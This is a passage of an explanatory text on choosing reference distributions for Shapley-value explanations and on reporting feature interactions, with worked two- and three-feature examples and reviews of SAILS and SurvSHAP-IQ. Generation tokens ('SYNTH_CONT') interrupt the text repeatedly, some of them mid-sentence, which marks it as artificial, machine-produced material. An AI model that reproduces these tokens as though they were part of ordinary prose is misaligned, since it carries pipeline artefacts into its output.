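The strongest case for the conditional reference is the search for proxies, where it is desirable to credit a feature that the model does not use. Kumar and colleagues connect this with a view they attribute to Adler and colleagues, that one should measure the information a feature carries even when the feature acts only through others. Enouen and Liu also use only the conditional reference, because they think the alternatives emphasise the algebra of a model too much and the statistics of its data too little.

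For other purposes, crediting features that the model does not use is a drawback. Sundararajan and Najmi found such credit in a linear model of data on 442 diabetes patients. Only three of the ten features had nonzero coefficients, yet the conditional Shapley values of the other seven were not zero.

Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. If we average only over patients in the data who match the case exactly, the only match may be the patient in question. Suppose every value in a case is unique in the data. Then knowing any one feature identifies the row, so v jumps from the average prediction to the final one as soon as the first feature is known. That feature gets all the credit in that order, and averaging over the orders gives all ten features the same credit, whatever the function. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data would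 be enough to cause this.

They tried averaging over patients whose values were close instead of identical, within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They found that the contributions depended on the width of this range, and they had no clear way to choose it. In practice, then, a conditional reference requires a second model, which describes how the features depend on each other, and errors in that model affect the explanation.

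### Comparing with a chosen case

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare the case with a single baseline, a method they call Baseline Shapley, and they report that a uniqueness theorem supports it. The method needs no distribution. It requires one prediction for each set of known features, whereas marginal and conditional references require an average over many. Features the model does not use get zero.

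A baseline also suits the way people ask for explanations. Kumar and colleagues cite Miller's review of the social sciences, which found that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The average prediction can be a poor comparison because there may be no case with that prediction. In the two-feature example, the average under distribution A is 2.5, but the model only ever predicts 0 or 10. It is more natural to ask why an applicant got 10 when another got 0 than to ask why the applicant got 10 rather than 2.5.

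It is hard to decide which other applicant to use for comparison. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) prefers to start from the average output because the choice of a comparison case "can be arbitrary". According to *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020), the standard practice is to set every feature in the baseline to zero, which is the average if the features have been standardised. If they haven't, zero may be a temperature or an income that nobody would choose deliberately. Any feature whose value equals its baseline value also gets no credit, however much it matters in other cases.

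Using a baseline can also produce impossible combinations of feature values. If the baseline applicant is 25 years old and the applicant in question has worked for 30 years, the calculation includes a 25-year-old with 30 years of work experience.

Sundararajan and Najmi also note that one can draw the baseline at random from a distribution and average the results. This gives the same contributions as the marginal reference, as the two-feature example shows for the case with both features on:

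| Baseline | Shapley value of 1 | Shapley value of 2 | Share of cases in A | Share of cases in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Only 1 on | 0 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Only 2 on | 10 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Both off | 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |

Weighting the rows by the shares in A gives 3.75 for each feature, and the shares in B give 3.5 and 2.5, the same numbers as before. None of the four comparisons gives 3.75 on its own. Averaging over the data still involves a choice of baseline, because the average blends every possible baseline in fixed proportions.

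### Matching the reference to the question

Fumagalli and colleagues offer practitioners a guide with four questions. Should the explanation cover one prediction or the whole model? Should it describe single features, groups of features or interactions? Should it account for the distribution of the features not at all, partially or fully? And should it include higher-order interactions not at all, partially or fully?

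The third question is about the reference, with baseline, marginal and conditional as the possible answers. The fourth is about sharing, although the only division it offers is the equal one. The guide doesn't say which answer suits which purpose, but the strengths and weaknesses of the references suggest the following:

| What someone wants to know | Suitable reference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
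| Why did this case get a different prediction from that one? | Baseline at that case | The answer holds only for that comparison |
| How does the program respond when we overwrite an input? | Marginal | Includes combinations that never occur |
| What does a feature's value tell us about the prediction? | Conditional | Gives credit to unused features and needs a model of the dependence |
| How well can single-feature curves describe the model in this population? | Data-weighted (Hooker) | Changes with the population |

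A bank may need more than one reference. The same feature could get a contribution of zero in a check of which inputs the model uses and a large one in a check for proxies, and both reports could be right. If the bank published only one of them without naming its reference, readers couldn't tell what it had checked.

### Can accuracy choose the reference?

Choosing the curves with the smallest mean squared error still requires choosing a distribution, because the error is an average over cases and depends on how they are weighted. In Lengerich and colleagues' definition, this choice appears as the weight w, which multiplies the squared error at each point.

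In the two-feature example under distribution B, the additive projection has a lower error than partial dependence. Now we keep the same curves but measure the error on data where the features are independent, with feature 1 still on in 50% of cases and feature 2 in 60%. The average prediction falls from 4 to 3, so we lower the constant in each explanation by 1. Partial dependence then has the lowest error, 6.00, followed by the averaged Shapley curves with 6.04 and the additive projection for B with 6.28. This reverses the order of the three under B, although F is unchanged.

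Any two rises strictly between 0 and 10 are the most accurate under some set of weights. One can find such weights by choosing the constant so that the additive function lies below F where the features match and above F where they differ, then giving each cell a weight inversely proportional to its error, as in the earlier calculation for B. Rises of 9 and 1, for example, are the most accurate if feature 1 is on without feature 2 in 1.9% of cases and each of the other three combinations makes up 32.7%.

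Even the baseline with both features off, which gives neither feature a main effect, fits this scheme. It is the limit as the weight on the both-on cell approaches zero, because two flat curves at 0 match the other three cells exactly.

Weighting errors by the data distribution makes sense when the aim is to reproduce a model's predictions for a certain population, because only errors on real cases matter then. This reason is weaker when the aim is to find out which inputs the model uses, since the most accurate curves under that weighting can give credit to an input the model ignores.

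Enouen and Liu use accuracy for a more modest purpose, to decide when to trust Shapley values. They advise training an additive model on the same data as the black box. If the additive model is as accurate, Shapley explanations of the black box can generally be trusted for that task, but if it is less accurate, the explanations may be hiding interactions. In a bird image classification task, they found a large accuracy gap between the two models.

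A large gap is a useful warning if the additive model was trained well. A small gap is less reassuring than Enouen and Liu suggest, because they also prove that some functions an additive model can represent exactly still have interaction terms under the conditional reference. For example, an additive model fits F = 10x₁ perfectly, but under distribution B the conditional Shapley value gave credit to the unused feature.

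### Reporting the interaction separately

One could also list the interaction beside the main effects instead of dividing it. This removes the need for a sharing rule and lets the reader see the interaction separately, which a single number per feature doesn't allow.

Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a language model that scores the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. The model scored "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" at 0.81 and the reference at 0.54. The word "but" had a negative effect by itself, yet its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive interactions with both "bad" and "enjoyable", which makes sense for a word that can reverse what came before it. They also analysed boosted trees that predict Californian house prices. Median income had almost no main effect there, but it had a strong effect once they counted its interactions in full, particularly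 those with latitude and longitude.

Reporting the interaction separately still requires choosing a reference. With both features on in the two-feature example, the interaction term ranged from −0.67 (conditional reference under distribution B) to 10 (baseline with both features off). A reader could conclude from −0.67 alone that the features overlap, or from 10 alone that they strongly reinforce each other.

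For two yes/no features, we could avoid choosing a reference by reporting the interaction effect I or all four predictions. This is harder with a third feature, because I can depend on its value. For F = x₁x₂x₃, the interaction effect between features 1 and 2 is 1 when x₃ = 1 and 0 when x₃ = 0. To report one number for the pair, we have to fix x₃ or average over it, and both require choosing a reference.

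### Stopping at pairs

A complete list of interactions is also too long to read. The 12 features of the bicycle data form 66 pairs, and larger groups add more interactions. Most tools therefore report only single features and pairs. They have to divide the larger interactions among these terms, which again requires choosing a rule for the division.

Take F = x₁x₂x₃ at the point where all three features equal 1, with a baseline of zero. The prediction is 1 if all three features are known and 0 otherwise, so the whole effect is a dividend of the triple. Three well-known indices fold it into singles and pairs as follows:

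- The Shapley-Taylor index leaves each single feature with its own dividend and divides the dividend of every larger group equally among the pairs in it. There are three pairs in a triple, so each gets 1/3 and the single features get 0.
- The n-Shapley values, limited to pairs, first compute an interaction index that gives each pair 1/(k − 1) of the dividend of any group of k features containing it. Here that is 1/2 per pair. Each single feature gets its ordinary Shapley value minus half of the values of its pairs, or 1/3 − ½·(½ + ½) = −1/6.
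- Faith-Shap, which Enouen and Liu attribute to Tsai and colleagues, chooses the singles and pairs whose sums come closest to v over all sets of known features, by weighted least squares. It must match v exactly when no features or all features are known.

The last of these takes a short calculation. By symmetry, each feature gets the same number a and each pair gets the same number b, with 3a + 3b = 1. The sum is a when one feature is known and 2a + b when two are known, and both should be 0. With three features, all these sets have equal weight, so we minimise a² + (2a + b)². Substituting b = 1/3 − a gives a² + (a + 1/3)², which is smallest at a = −1/6, so b = 1/2.

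Faith-Shap and the n-Shapley values agree here, but not for a product of four features:

| Index, limited to pairs | Three features: single | Three features: pair | Four features: single | Four features: pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |
| n-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |

The singles and pairs in each row add up to 1, so the total gives no reason to prefer one index over another. Faith-Shap gives each single feature −1/6, which suggests that the feature lowers the prediction by itself, although switching on one feature in the product changes nothing. Shapley-Taylor correctly gives each single feature 0, but with two features known it implies a value of 1/3, which should be 0. Faith-Shap is off by 1/6 on each of the six sets with one or two known features, so its squared errors total 1/6, compared with 1/3 for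 Shapley-Taylor. Faith-Shap therefore approximates v better, but Shapley-Taylor is easier to read.

If F has no interactions among three or more features under the chosen reference, all three indices return the dividends themselves, so the choice of index doesn't matter. This result is part of a connection between Shapley values and additive models that Bordt and von Luxburg worked out in 2023. As we allow larger groups, the n-Shapley values move from the ordinary Shapley values towards the dividends, which are the terms of an additive model with one term for each group of features.

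When a generalized additive model with pair terms reproduces the predictions, one can often read the explanation directly from it. According to Enouen and Liu, the earlier work characterised the best-fitting additive models only for independent features, and they extend this characterisation to dependent features under the conditional reference. For the marginal and baseline references, the algebra connecting the terms to the Shapley values holds whether or not the features are dependent.

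### Tools for displaying interactions

Several recent tools, some of them reviewed in *SAILS* (Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues, 2026), try to show interactions without dividing them among single features. The network plots in the shapiq software show which features interact and how strongly, but not what form the interaction takes. Other methods split the data into regions, such as weekdays and weekends, so that one curve per region describes a feature's effect better than a single curve for all the data. This works well when the interacting feature is a category, but less well when the effect changes gradually with a feature such as temperature.

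SAILS builds on accumulated local effects. It divides the range of one feature into intervals and, for each row in an interval, computes the slope of the prediction across that interval. At a fixed value of the feature, these slopes can differ between rows only because of interactions. If F = x₁³ + x₂ + 0.5x₁x₂, for example, the slope in x₁ is 3x₁² + 0.5x₂, so at any given x₁ all the variation comes from 0.5x₂. In each interval, SAILS fits an additive model that predicts the slopes from the other features. It then tests which of those features matter, classifies the form of each interaction and plots it.

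Heiß and colleagues applied it to boosted trees that predict hourly power consumption in Tetouan, Morocco, and explain 92% of the variance in the test data. The interaction between sunlight and temperature raised the prediction when both were low, which they attribute to lighting and heating, and when both were high, probably because of cooling. Separate curves for sunlight and temperature couldn't show this pattern.

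SAILS also needs a reference, because it centres the interaction curves under the distribution of the data. In simulations with independent features and only two-way interactions, it identified the form of every interaction correctly. When features were strongly correlated, it sometimes could not test whether an interaction was a product of two single-feature functions, because too few values of the other feature occurred in every interval. Effects of three-way interactions also appeared in the curves for pairs, as they do in the indices.

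Langbein and colleagues developed SurvSHAP-IQ for models that predict how long patients survive. It computes Shapley interactions separately at each point in time, so an interaction between two features can grow, fade or change sign over the years after a diagnosis. The user must choose either a marginal or a conditional reference. The user must also choose whether to explain the log-hazard, the hazard or the survival probability, because an effect that is constant on one scale can appear to vary over time on another.
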